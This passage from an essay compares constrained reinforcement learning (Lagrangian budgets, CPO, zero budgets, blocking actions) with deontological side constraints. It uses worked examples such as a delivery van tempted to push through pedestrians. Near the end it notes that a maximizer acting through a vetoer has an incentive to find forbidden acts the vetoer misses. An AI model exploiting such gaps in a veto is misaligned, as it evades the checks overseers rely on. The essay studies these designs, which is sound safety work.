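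In a CMDP the lowest bound is exact, because the constrained problem can be written as a linear program, which has the same optimal value as its dual. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) stress in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this holds even though the problem is not convex in the policy, which would normally lead one to expect a gap between the two values.

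A best policy $\pi^*$ and a best multiplier $\lambda^*$ then form a saddle point:

$$L(\pi,\lambda^*)\;\le\;L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)\;\le\;L(\pi^*,\lambda)\qquad\text{for every }\pi\text{ and every }\lambda\ge0.$$

The agent cannot gain by changing its policy while $\lambda^*$ stays fixed, and the opponent cannot gain by changing the multiplier while $\pi^*$ stays fixed.

The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is also a price. Write $V(d)$ for the best reward available with budget $d$. If the designer changes the budget to $d'$, the old multiplier still gives an upper bound on what the agent can earn:

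$$V(d')\;\le\;V(d)+\lambda^*(d'-d).$$

The right-hand side is a straight line that touches $V$ at $d$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Its slope $\lambda^*$ is therefore the rate at which the agent's expected reward rises as the budget grows. The delivery van earns $6+4d$ for budgets between 0 and 1, so $\lambda^*$ is 4 in that range, and raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the expected reward from 6.8 to 7.2. With a budget of 2, which the van could never use up, $\lambda^*$ would be 0.

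### An agent that breaks a rule one time in five

A smaller example leaves only the choice itself. In each episode the agent either breaks a rule, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or abstains, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The budget is 0.2. If $v$ is the probability of a violation, the expected reward is $10v$ and the expected cost is $v$, so the best policy violates 20% of the time and earns 2 per episode. The Lagrangian is

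$$L(v,\lambda)=10v-\lambda(v-0.2)=(10-\lambda)\,v+0.2\lambda.$$

When $\lambda<10$, the agent does best with $v=1$, so $D(\lambda)=10-0.8\lambda$. When $\lambda>10$, it does best with $v=0$, so $D(\lambda)=0.2\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda^*=10$, where $D$ reaches its minimum of 2, the same amount the constrained agent earns.

| Price of a violation ($\lambda$) | Net reward from violating | Best policy at that price |
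|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | Violate every time |
| 10 | 0 | Every policy ties |
| 10.1 | −0.1 | Never violate |

No penalty makes violating 20% of the time better than every other policy. At the correct penalty, 10, an agent that violates in every episode scores as well as one that never violates.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this kind of tie to show why finding $\lambda^*$ and then training an ordinary agent on the single reward $r-\lambda^*c$ may not solve the constrained problem. The constrained solution is always among the best policies for $r-\lambda^*c$, but when it has to randomize, infinitely many other policies are equally good for that reward. The ordinary agent may settle on a deterministic one, which will either exceed the budget or leave part of it unused.

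The post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so her own even mixture is no better than always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Only the even mixture leaves him nothing to exploit. The same test selects the 20% policy. If the agent always violates, $L=10-0.8\lambda$, so the opponent raises $\lambda$. If it never violates, $L=0.2\lambda$, so the opponent sets $\lambda$ to zero. Under the 20% policy, $L$ equals 2 for every $\lambda$, so the opponent gains nothing by changing it.

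Replacing $r-\lambda^*c$ with another reward would not make $v=0.2$ the unique optimum. If violating earns any reward $a$ and abstaining earns any reward $b$, the expected total is $b+(a-b)v$. This is linear in $v$, so it is either flat or highest at one end of the range.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove a more general result for problems in which the agent minimizes a convex function of its occupancy measure, a class that includes CMDPs. For some of these problems, no fixed reward for each state and action produces exactly the same set of best policies. Their example is an agent that should spread its visits as evenly as possible, which may be impossible with a deterministic policy. In their method for solving such problems, one player sets new rewards each round and another learns a policy for them. The average of the occupancy measures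 across rounds converges to the solution.

In the small example, five saved policies could produce that average if one always violates the rule, the other four never do, and one of the five is drawn at random before each episode. A manufacturer could meet the same expected-cost limit by selling five machines, one of which breaks the rule at every opportunity.

The shortcut works when only one policy maximizes the weighted reward at $\lambda^*$. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that every constrained solution maximizes this reward, so that one policy must be the constrained solution.

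Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a single reward, computed from the latest step, can represent an agent's preferences between uncertain outcomes only if those preferences obey five axioms. Four come from standard expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns timing. An agent with a budget violates two of the standard four if it prefers anything within the budget to anything over it and otherwise prefers more reward.

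Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. The agent in the example prefers certain abstention to a certain violation, because the violation exceeds the budget. If each option instead has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, with abstention otherwise, the chance of a violation has an expected cost of 0.1, which is within the budget, and an expected reward of 1. The agent now prefers that option, so its preference has reversed, which violates independence.

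Continuity requires that if one outcome is best, one worst and one in between, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the budget is 20%, and the best outcome is violating 20% of the time, the middle one is never violating, and the worst is always violating. Any chance of the worst, however small, puts the mixture over budget and makes it worse than never violating. With no chance of the worst, the mixture is better than never violating, so no mixture is exactly as good and continuity fails.

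These failures show that a budget is not equivalent to a utility function, but they don't make it any more like a side constraint. The agent that reverses its preference refuses an option that is certain to involve a violation and accepts one with a one-in-ten chance of the same violation, only because the second option has a lower expected cost.

### How a learning agent finds the price

In practice, nobody knows $\lambda^*$ in advance, because it depends on transition probabilities that the agent has yet to learn. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the algorithms Tetteh and Fleming tested, adjusts the multiplier during training. It combines the Lagrangian with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. Ray and colleagues used it as one of the baselines for their collection of safety tasks.

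Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe a method built on the same loop, with an extra correction. Without the correction, each iteration runs as follows:

1. The agent follows its current policy for a batch of episodes and records rewards and costs.
2. For each action it took, it estimates an advantage: how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average from that state. It estimates a second advantage for cost.
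3. It adjusts the policy to favour actions with a high reward advantage and a low cost advantage, with cost multiplied by $\lambda$. PPO removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in a single iteration.
4. It updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size.

In the 20% example, this rule never settles if the agent always adopts the best policy for the current $\lambda$. Let $\eta=0.25$ and start at $\lambda=9.97$. The agent violates, its cost is 0.8 over budget, and $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 to 10.17. The agent then abstains. Each abstention is 0.2 under budget and lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05, so after four of them $\lambda$ is back at 9.97 and the agent violates again. Over training, it violates in one round out of five, which meets the budget, but it never follows the 20% policy in any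 round. If the designer stops training and deploys the latest policy, the agent will either always violate or never violate.

Neural networks change more gradually than this, but they can swing too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested a gradual method on a monitoring problem with three regions. From the centre, the agent must move to one of two outer regions, where it can then stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss achieves this. When the multipliers on both requirements are 1, all policies tie because every region gives the same reward. When both are lower, the agent spends half its time in the centre, and when either is above 1, it stays permanently in one outer region. After almost 400,000 training runs, the learned policy was still switching between staying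 in an outer region and leaving it, and in one cycle it switched about 8,000 runs after the multiplier had crossed 1.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reports a simulation with one state and two actions in which the policy converged when the multiplier changed quickly and the policy changed slowly. With the speeds reversed, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. According to the post, almost all papers on learning in CMDPs that use two speeds have the policy change quickly and the multiplier slowly.

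Engineers have other remedies. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a controller. The usual rule adds up past errors, and a controller that responds only to accumulated error tends to overshoot. They add terms that respond to the present excess and to how fast it is changing. Belouadah and colleagues raise the price at once whenever the policy is over budget. While it is, the cost gradient has an effective weight of

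$$\lambda+\alpha w\,(J_c-d)_+,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and $w$ is smaller where cost responds sharply to a change in the policy. Both methods make the price respond faster, and both still steer the agent by reward minus a price times cost.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. They add the multiplier to the state, so that the policy becomes $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$, and train it to act well at every value of the multiplier. After deployment, the multiplier keeps changing by the same rule, so it records how far the agent has fallen short. If some policy meets the requirements with room to spare, and each round gives an estimate that is right on average, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1. The average reward also comes within an amount proportional to $\eta$ of the best possible. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward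 CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) develops a related method that keeps a running record of the constraint in the state and adjusts the reward by a bounded amount as the record changes.

This solves the engineering problem correctly, but it is an odd solution to the moral problem. In the small example, the agent's last four abstentions lower the penalty enough for it to violate again. On the side-constraint view, past restraint does not make the next violation permissible. The method also starts the penalty at zero when the agent is deployed. With $\eta=0.25$, each violation adds 0.2 to the penalty, so the agent breaks the rule fifty times in a row before the penalty reaches 10. After 200 episodes with no temptation, the penalty would be back at zero and the agent could break the rule another fifty times. A smaller step size brings the reward closer to the best possible but makes these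 runs longer. The long-run violation rate is still 20%.

### Constrained policy optimization, step by step

CPO computes a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one forward. Methods like PPO-Lagrangian are guaranteed to meet the budget only once they have converged, so Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed CPO to keep every policy during training close to meeting it.

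The policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta_k$. From a batch of episodes CPO estimates the gradient $g_r$, the direction in which reward rises fastest as the parameters change, and the gradient $g_c$, which does the same for cost. It also estimates the current excess $e=J_c(\pi_k)-d$. It then chooses a change $\Delta$ in the parameters by solving a simplified problem:

$$\max_\Delta\; g_r^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+g_c^\top\Delta\le0,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta.$$

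The objective and the first constraint use linear approximations of reward and cost near the current policy. The first constraint requires the predicted cost after the update to be within the budget. The second keeps the new policy inside a trust region, where these approximations are still reasonable. The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the probabilities of actions, and $\delta$ is the largest change allowed.

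When the trust region limits the step, the solution is

$$\Delta=\frac1\kappa\,H^{-1}\bigl(g_r-\lambda g_c\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier on cost and $\kappa$ the multiplier on the trust region. (Achiam and colleagues write $\nu$ for the first and $\lambda$ for the second.) The bracket is again the reward gradient minus a price times the cost gradient. The matrix only rescales it to allow for how sensitive the policy is to each parameter.

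A two-parameter example shows how the multiplier $\lambda$ depends on where the policy stands relative to its budget. Let $H$ be the identity matrix, $g_r=(3,1)$ and $g_c=(1,0)$, so that only the first parameter affects cost. If the policy is far enough below budget, $\lambda=0$ and CPO follows the reward gradient $(3,1)$. If it is exactly at the budget, $\lambda=3$ and CPO follows $g_r-\lambda g_c=(0,1)$, which increases reward without adding cost. If it is over budget, $\lambda$ exceeds 3 and CPO decreases the first parameter, which lowers cost.

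In the 20% example, with $v$ as the only parameter, the gradients are 10 and 1. At $v=0.2$ the multiplier is 10 and the bracket is $10-10\times1=0$, so the policy doesn't change. Every policy ties at this multiplier, but CPO can stop at 20% because it keeps the inequality as well as the multiplier.

Sampling errors and curvature can make the proposed step break the constraint after all. CPO therefore shortens the step until its estimates satisfy the constraint. Sometimes the policy is so far over budget that no step within the trust region would bring it back. With a single constraint, CPO then drops reward altogether and takes a recovery step:

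$$\Delta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_c^\top H^{-1}g_c}}\;H^{-1}g_c.$$

This update moves the policy as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest. It is the only update in which reward has no weight, and it happens only after the agent has exceeded its cost budget.

Achiam and colleagues also prove a limit on how far over budget an update can go. For the trust-region update that the linearized problem approximates,

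$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one. The original CPO experiments used $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$, which makes the last term about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_c$. Even with $\epsilon_c=0.01$, the bound would allow an excess of 56, against budgets of 10 or less. This bound is a worst case, and CPO kept costs close to the limit in those experiments, though Ray and colleagues later found that it performed poorly compared with Lagrangian methods.

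### Fixing the price or fixing the number

A designer can fix the penalty for each violation and let the number of violations vary, or set a budget and let the implied penalty vary. The budget fixes the expected number of violations as long as the agent would gain reward by exceeding it. Governments face a similar choice between taxing each tonne of pollution and capping the total.

Designers have good practical reasons to prefer the cap. Achiam and colleagues compared it with fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot maximized its reward and incurred enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided cost and never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a suitable penalty by itself. Ray and colleagues point out that, in general, a designer cannot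 translate between a safety requirement and the right penalty before running the algorithm. In the 20% example, the translation fails even with perfect knowledge, because the penalty is 10 for every budget strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who knew only the penalty could not tell whether the designer meant to permit violations in 1% of episodes or in 99%.

The moral difference appears when the reward for a violation changes and everything else stays the same.

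| Reward for a violation | Violation rate with a fixed penalty of 15 | Violation rate with a budget of 0.2 | Price under the budget ($\lambda^*$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 20% | 10 |
| 20 | 100% | 20% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 20% | 0.01 |

The second row favours the budget. A large enough reward will outweigh any fixed penalty, and the agent will then violate the prohibition at every opportunity. Under a budget, no reward is large enough to make the agent exceed the limit. Nozick's side constraints also hold however good the goal is, so in this respect a budget resembles them more than a penalty does.

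The third row counts against it. For a gain of one hundredth of a unit, the agent still breaks the rule in a fifth of all episodes. The weight that the budget implicitly puts on each violation falls until the agent uses its full allowance. A consequentialist who gave violations even a modest weight would refuse this trade, and so would a moderate deontologist, who makes exceptions only when a great deal is at stake.

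A designer can repair this by subtracting a fixed penalty of 5 per violation from the reward while keeping the budget of 0.2. The agent then won't commit a violation to gain less than 5, and it violates at most 20% of the time for larger gains. But it still violates whenever the gain is large enough and the budget allows it.

When there are several temptations, the budget goes first to those that yield the most reward per unit of cost. Suppose the van meets three on its rounds and its budget is again 0.2 per run.

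| Temptation | Times per run | Reward | Cost | Reward per unit of cost | How often the van does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through at the station crossing | 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | Every time |
| Push through at the market crossing | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Half the time |
| Drive along a crowded pavement | 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 2 | Never |

Pushing through at the station uses 0.1 of the budget, and the remaining 0.1 covers half of the occasions at the market. The Lagrange multiplier is 3, the reward per unit of cost at the market, where the budget runs out. Driving along the pavement would earn the most per occasion, but the van never does it because the designer rated the harm ten times worse. To that extent the cost function works as intended, since graver wrongs require greater gains.

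Endangering people is the same wrong at both crossings and has the same cost, but the van treats the two groups differently because it gains more by endangering those at the station. How it treats one group also depends on how often it can gain by endangering the other. If the city builds a footbridge at the station, the van no longer gains by endangering people there, so it spends the whole budget at the market and pushes through there every time. The expected cost per run is still 0.2. If instead the chance to gain at the station comes up twice as often, the van spends the whole budget there and never endangers people at the market.

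In that last case, a fixed penalty would make the van behave the same way. Any penalty between 3 and 8 makes it push through at the station every time and do neither of the other things. So a budget is sometimes just a weighted sum. In general, every solvable CMDP of the kind considered here has some $\lambda^*$ at which its solution is among the best policies for $r-\lambda^*c$. At the optimum, the agent trades violations for reward at one rate, taking those that yield more than $\lambda^*$ per unit of cost and leaving those that yield less.

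A fixed $\lambda$ cannot replace the budget. The right $\lambda$ depends on the rewards, the transition probabilities and the starting states, and when any of these changes, keeping the same expected total requires a new $\lambda$. When the solution has to randomize, even the right $\lambda$ does not determine whether the agent violates the prohibition always, never or one time in five.

Ray and colleagues argue for separating "don't"s from "do"s on the grounds that a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, whereas a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the machine is building. The cost function does carry over, but its weight relative to the reward changes with the task. With the same positive budget for strikes, a robot whose new job gives it more to gain from hitting people has a higher weight on strikes and hits people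 no more often on average. If the new job gives it almost nothing to gain, the weight is near zero, and a robot that solves its problem exactly will still hit people as often as the budget allows.

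## Does a budget of zero make a prohibition?

Every agent so far has broken its rule because the budget allowed some expected cost. The obvious fix is to set $d=0$. If costs are never negative, this prevents violations, and the proof is short.

### From an average to a guarantee

Let $C=\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)$ be the total cost of one episode, so that $J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]$. Suppose that every violation has a positive cost, that nothing else costs anything, and that $\gamma>0$. An episode whose cost reaches some level $\epsilon>0$ adds at least $\epsilon$ to the average, weighted by its probability, and no episode subtracts anything. So

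$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\;\ge\;\epsilon\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C\ge\epsilon)\qquad\text{for every }\epsilon>0.$$

If the left side is zero, $\Pr_\pi(C\ge\epsilon)$ must be zero for every $\epsilon$, however small, and $C$ is therefore 0 with probability 1. A single violation would have made $C$ positive. In the other direction, a policy that never commits a violation never incurs a cost. Hence

$$J_c(\pi)\le0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{at least one violation})=0.$$

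The limit on an average has become an almost-sure constraint, one that holds with probability 1.

Occupancy measures give the same result for single acts. The expected cost is $\sum\rho c$, where $\rho$ is the occupancy measure, and a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. So $\pi(a\mid s)=0$ for every forbidden act $a$ in every state $s$ the agent can reach, which is almost the condition a designer would write for a side constraint.

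A budget of zero removes most of the oddities of positive budgets. Late violations still break the constraint, because a discount weight such as $0.99^{500}$ is small but positive. An agent that meets a temptation in a fraction $\beta$ of episodes gives in with probability $0/\beta=0$, however rare the temptation is. Plans stay consistent over time, since the agent faces the same limit of zero at every state it reaches. During training, no policy can be under budget, so good episodes cannot offset bad ones, and the signed and strict totals of overspending are equal.

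The agent doesn't need to randomize either. A planner can delete the forbidden acts, then any state that has no acts left, then any act that might lead to such a state, and repeat until there is nothing left to delete. The result is an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic best policy. If the delivery van could not wait at the crossing, for example, the planner would also delete the short cut, because taking it would leave the van with no permitted act.

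A budget of zero still leaves the policy unconstrained in states that the agent never reaches. With this budget, the van takes the main road and earns 6. It never arrives at the crossing, so its cost is zero, and its policy satisfies the constraint even if it would push through there every time. If roadworks then diverted the van to the crossing, such a policy would drive it into the pedestrians' path. A designer can close this gap by giving every state a small chance of being the starting point. As long as each state offers a permissible way to continue, this forces $\pi(a\mid s)=0$ wherever action $a$ is prohibited in state $s$.

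### Costs below zero

The proof depends on costs being non-negative. Suppose that leaving the depot costs $-0.2$, pushing through still costs 1, and the budget is zero. The constraint is now $pq-0.2\le0$, which is equivalent to the old budget of 0.2, so the van again pushes through on one run in five. Any budget $d$ can be rewritten as a budget of zero by making the first step of each run cost $-d$, so a budget of zero need not make a prohibition when costs can be negative.

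The example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, where starts on the right offset moves from the left, has this structure. In moral terms, good conduct offsets violations. Negative costs also occur in practice, including in the training of language models. Setting each negative cost to zero before adding up the costs restores the guarantee.

### A penalty that is large enough

A finite penalty can do the same work as a zero budget if the MDP is finite and some policy avoids violations altogether. Write $V(0)$ for the most that a violation-free policy can earn. An agent that maximizes $J_r-\lambda J_c$ will reject a policy with positive cost if $J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)<V(0)$. Rearranged for all such policies at once, the condition on the penalty is

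$$\lambda\;>\;\bar\lambda=\max_{\pi:\,J_c(\pi)>0}\;\frac{J_r(\pi)-V(0)}{J_c(\pi)}.$$

The fraction is the extra reward a policy gains for each unit of expected cost. Only the finitely many deterministic policies need checking, because every other policy's reward and cost are weighted averages of theirs, and averaging cannot produce a better ratio than the best one among them. So $\bar\lambda$ is finite, and any non-negative penalty above it makes every best policy violation-free. For the van, only one deterministic policy breaks the rule, and its ratio is $(10-6)/1=4$, so a penalty of 4.01 keeps the van away from the pedestrians as reliably as a zero budget does.

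The required penalty can be very large when violations are unlikely. Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take an action that earns some reward and has a small chance of causing a violation, which has a cost of 1.

| Gain from the act | Chance of a violation | Penalty must exceed | What an agent with a penalty of 1,001 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | Refuses |
| 10 | 0.001 | 10,000 | Acts every time |
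| 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | Acts every time |

An agent with a zero budget refuses in all three rows. A penalty of 1,001 enforces the prohibition in the world it was computed for, but not when the reward rises. In the second row, the act is worth $10-1.001=8.999$ after the penalty. A zero budget, like Nozick's constraints, holds whatever the reward, while a penalty has the same effect only over a certain range of rewards.

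Outside finite problems, a sufficient penalty may not exist. Suppose the van chooses a speed $x$ between 0 and 1 on a narrow street, gains $x$, and hits someone with probability $x^2$. The ratio of gain to risk is $1/x$, which grows without limit as the van slows down. With a penalty of $\lambda$, the van maximizes $x-\lambda x^2$ by choosing $x=1/(2\lambda)$. If the penalty is 1,000, it drives at 0.0005 and hits someone about once in four million runs. A higher penalty makes this rarer, but no finite penalty makes the van stop, as a zero budget does.

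In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar turn the idea of a sufficient penalty into a method for designing moral agents. They give the agent an individual reward for doing its job and an ethical reward with two parts, a penalty for breaking norms and a bonus for praiseworthy acts. A policy counts as ethical if no policy scores better on either part. They look for a weight on the ethical reward such that any policy maximizing the weighted sum of the two rewards is ethical and earns as much individual reward as an ethical policy can.

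They prove that such a weight exists whenever there is an ethical policy at all. The argument resembles the one for $\bar\lambda$. Each unethical policy falls short on the ethical reward by some amount, so a large enough weight makes it worse overall than an ethical policy. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, one weight is large enough for all of them. To find the smallest such weight, their algorithm first computes the policies that are best for some positive weight. It then takes the two with the highest ethical scores and solves for the weight at which the first becomes better overall than the second.

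They test the method on a small game in which a robot has to reach its goal but finds rubbish in its way. It can push the rubbish at another robot, which breaks a norm, or take it to a bin, which is praiseworthy. Three policies matter in this game.

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish aside without regard for the other robot | 4.67 | −5 | Below about 0.52 |
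| Respects the norm | 1.43 | 1.2 | Between about 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Takes the rubbish to a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71 and trained the robot with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Within 1,500 episodes, the robot had settled on taking the rubbish to a bin. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) later applied the approach to a conversational survey agent, which learned to question people respectfully while still gathering information.

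The guarantee holds only for the environment that the algorithm analysed. If the individual rewards in the rubbish game were ten times larger, the necessary weight would rise from 0.7 to 7. At a weight of 0.71, the careless policy would then score about 43, compared with 15 for respecting the norm and 8 for using the bin. The designer would have to notice the change and rerun the algorithm.

The definition of an ethical policy is also limited, because it requires only the least expected norm-breaking that any policy can achieve, which may be more than zero. Where some norm-breaking is unavoidable, the method minimizes the total, as a harm target would. If a praiseworthy act sometimes requires breaking a norm, there may be no policy that scores best on both parts of the definition, and the existence proof no longer applies.

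### Training at zero, and blocking the act

Although a zero budget is much better behaved, the usual algorithms for training agents need some slack. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee assumes that some policy meets the requirements with room to spare, and Zuo and colleagues' learner starts with a safety margin inside the limit. Neither is possible when $d=0$, because no policy can have an expected cost below zero.

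The slack keeps the multiplier under control. For any policy $\bar\pi$ that stays strictly under the budget, the Lagrangian bound from the previous section rearranges to

$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{V(d)-J_r(\bar\pi)}{d-J_c(\bar\pi)}.$$

At $d=0$, there is no such policy and no such bound. In the van's problem, every multiplier of 4 or more solves the dual problem equally well, so if the learner reaches a very high multiplier, nothing lowers it again.

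The update rule makes this worse, because no policy can be under budget at $d=0$, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. This does no harm under ideal conditions. The agent that gains 10 from each violation, starting with a multiplier of 0 and $\eta=0.25$, breaks the rule at most 41 times and then abstains for good. But a neural-network policy typically gives every action some positive probability. If it keeps breaking the rule in one episode out of a thousand, each update adds 0.00025 to the multiplier on average, and a million updates add about 250, even though the agent's conduct has stopped improving. Eventually the cost term far outweighs the reward, and small errors in the estimated cost, multiplied by a huge number, can push the policy in almost any direction.

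A designer who knows which acts are forbidden can remove them from the agent's options instead of penalizing them. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning such restrictions, which they called side-constraints, from human feedback. These would cover outcomes that an agent must avoid altogether, such as a personal assistant writing certain emails or a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients. They argued that blocking an action can work better than attaching a large negative reward to it, because a larger reward later could make up for the negative one. The agent might even be mistaken about that later reward. If it wrongly predicts a gain of 10,000, a penalty of 1,001 will not stop it, but blocking the action will.

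Leike and colleagues mention two ways to impose a learned constraint: blocking individual actions, and enforcing constraints when the policy is updated, for which they cite the CPO paper. These differ morally because a block sets $\pi(a\mid s)=0$, while CPO with a positive budget still allows some expected cost. The main drawback they see is the burden on people, who have to understand in advance which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes.

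*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) sketches a design with two separately trained parts. A maximizer looks for the most rewarding action but can act only through a vetoer, which blocks anything too risky. Because forbidden proposals are never carried out, the maximizer should learn to assign them no value. The veto applies however much reward is at stake, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. The vetoer still has to recognize forbidden acts, and the maximizer has an incentive to find ones that it misses.

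### When every option carries some risk

Pushing through a crowd is an act the van can avoid, but hitting someone is an outcome that has some chance of happening on every drive. If the rule forbids hitting people and the chance is one in a million on either road, a zero budget rules out both routes. If the van can stay at the depot without risk, it has to stay there forever. If even a parked van might roll into someone, no policy satisfies the constraint.

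If every policy has an expected cost above zero, a Lagrangian method keeps running and its multiplier keeps growing. In a finite MDP, once the multiplier is high enough, the best response is a policy with the lowest expected cost, and reward only breaks ties. The designer asked for no violations, but the resulting agent minimizes their expected number. This is what Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights, here given absolute priority over the agent's other goals.

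Ordinary life is full of such risks. Lazar points out in *Duty and Doubt* that people drive past one another at lethal speeds, sometimes just to buy chocolate. He is a deontologist, but concedes that deontologists have no systematic account of how to act under uncertainty.

Critics have used this gap to argue against absolutism. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, considered how an absolute prohibition could apply to acts that might or might not break it, and Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, restates their argument with the case of a doctor who must never harm a patient. She has to choose between two drugs, one of which will cure the patient and the other harm him, and she doesn't know which is which. There are three candidate rules:

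- Forbid any act with some chance of harm. This rules out both drugs, and nearly everything else that anyone does.
- Forbid only acts that are certain to do harm. This rules out almost nothing.
- Forbid acts whose chance of harm exceeds a threshold $t$.

The threshold seems reasonable for one patient but leads to conflicting requirements for two. Let $t$ be 0.05, and suppose that the best available drug has a 3% chance of harming each patient. The doctor may treat either one, but if she treats both, the chance of harming at least one is $1-0.97^2\approx0.059$, which is over the threshold. The threshold therefore implies that she ought to treat each patient and ought not to treat both.

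A zero budget on harm is the first of these rules. But a designer can also write the threshold rule as a zero budget, by assigning a cost of 1 to any act whose chance of harm exceeds $t$ and 0 to every other act. The budget then enforces the threshold without exception, which leads to the same contradiction about the two patients.

One reply is that the doctor may treat both patients, because each has a right against being put at too much risk but the pair has no such right. Lee-Stronach answers with a single patient who has three conditions. Each drug is safe enough taken alone but the whole course is not, so the same person's right is at stake whether the drugs are assessed separately or together. He accepts that Smith and Jackson are correct about theories that forbid a kind of act whatever the alternatives are, but argues that few moral theories need to take that form. A rule that sets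 $\pi(a\mid s)=0$ does take that form, so his concession applies to the formal side constraint.

He distinguishes three problems for theories that give one moral consideration priority over another. His example is an official who is deciding whether to raise a speed limit and thinks no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death.

The permissiveness problem arises if deaths count as infinitely bad. Any option with some risk of death then has an expected value of minus infinity, so all such options tie and the official is permitted to choose the most dangerous one. Lee-Stronach avoids this by giving safety and satisfaction separate, finite scores and using satisfaction only to break ties in safety.

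That leads to the low-risk problem, because even the smallest difference in expected safety then determines the choice. In one of his cases, raising the limit has a 0.1% chance of an outcome with a safety value of −1,000, and keeping it has a 45% chance of one with −2. The expected values are −1 and −0.9, so the official must keep the limit, although raising it would almost certainly do no harm. He proposes that she ignore possibilities below a probability cut-off. The cut-off should vary with the context, and she should use the one that would produce the highest expected moral value if she followed it as a rule.

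Cut-offs bring back the agglomeration problem, which is the general form of the doctor's contradiction. Here he answers that the contradiction comes from switching between two descriptions of the decision. The official first has to settle whether she cares about the risk to particular groups or the risk that anyone dies. The theory then gives a single verdict.

These answers give consistent guidance, but the official who follows them is maximizing expected safety. Lee-Stronach says that considerations of the same rank may be traded against each other. The official would therefore accept one death to prevent two, and so would an agent trained with an ever-growing multiplier. Lee-Stronach defends a harm target that takes priority over lesser goods, which isn't what Scheffler means by a restriction.

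### Filtering acts by their expected harm

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to ignoring small probabilities. In the paper's example, two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each have a missile to test, with a 0.4% chance of hitting civilians. Boris's would hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 and 101 people, with equal probability. If commanders ignore possibilities below 0.3%, Boris is forbidden to fire but Doris is allowed to, because her risk is split into two possibilities of 0.2% each. An expected cost does not have this flaw, since it is 0.4 deaths for both commanders.

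His own proposal, filtered maximization, has two stages. The agent first gives each outcome a "duty value", say −10 million for each person it kills, and discards any act whose expected duty value is below a threshold, say −1,000. It then chooses the remaining act with the highest overall expected value, still counting a killing as very bad. With these numbers, an act passes the filter only if its expected number of killings is at most 1/10,000.

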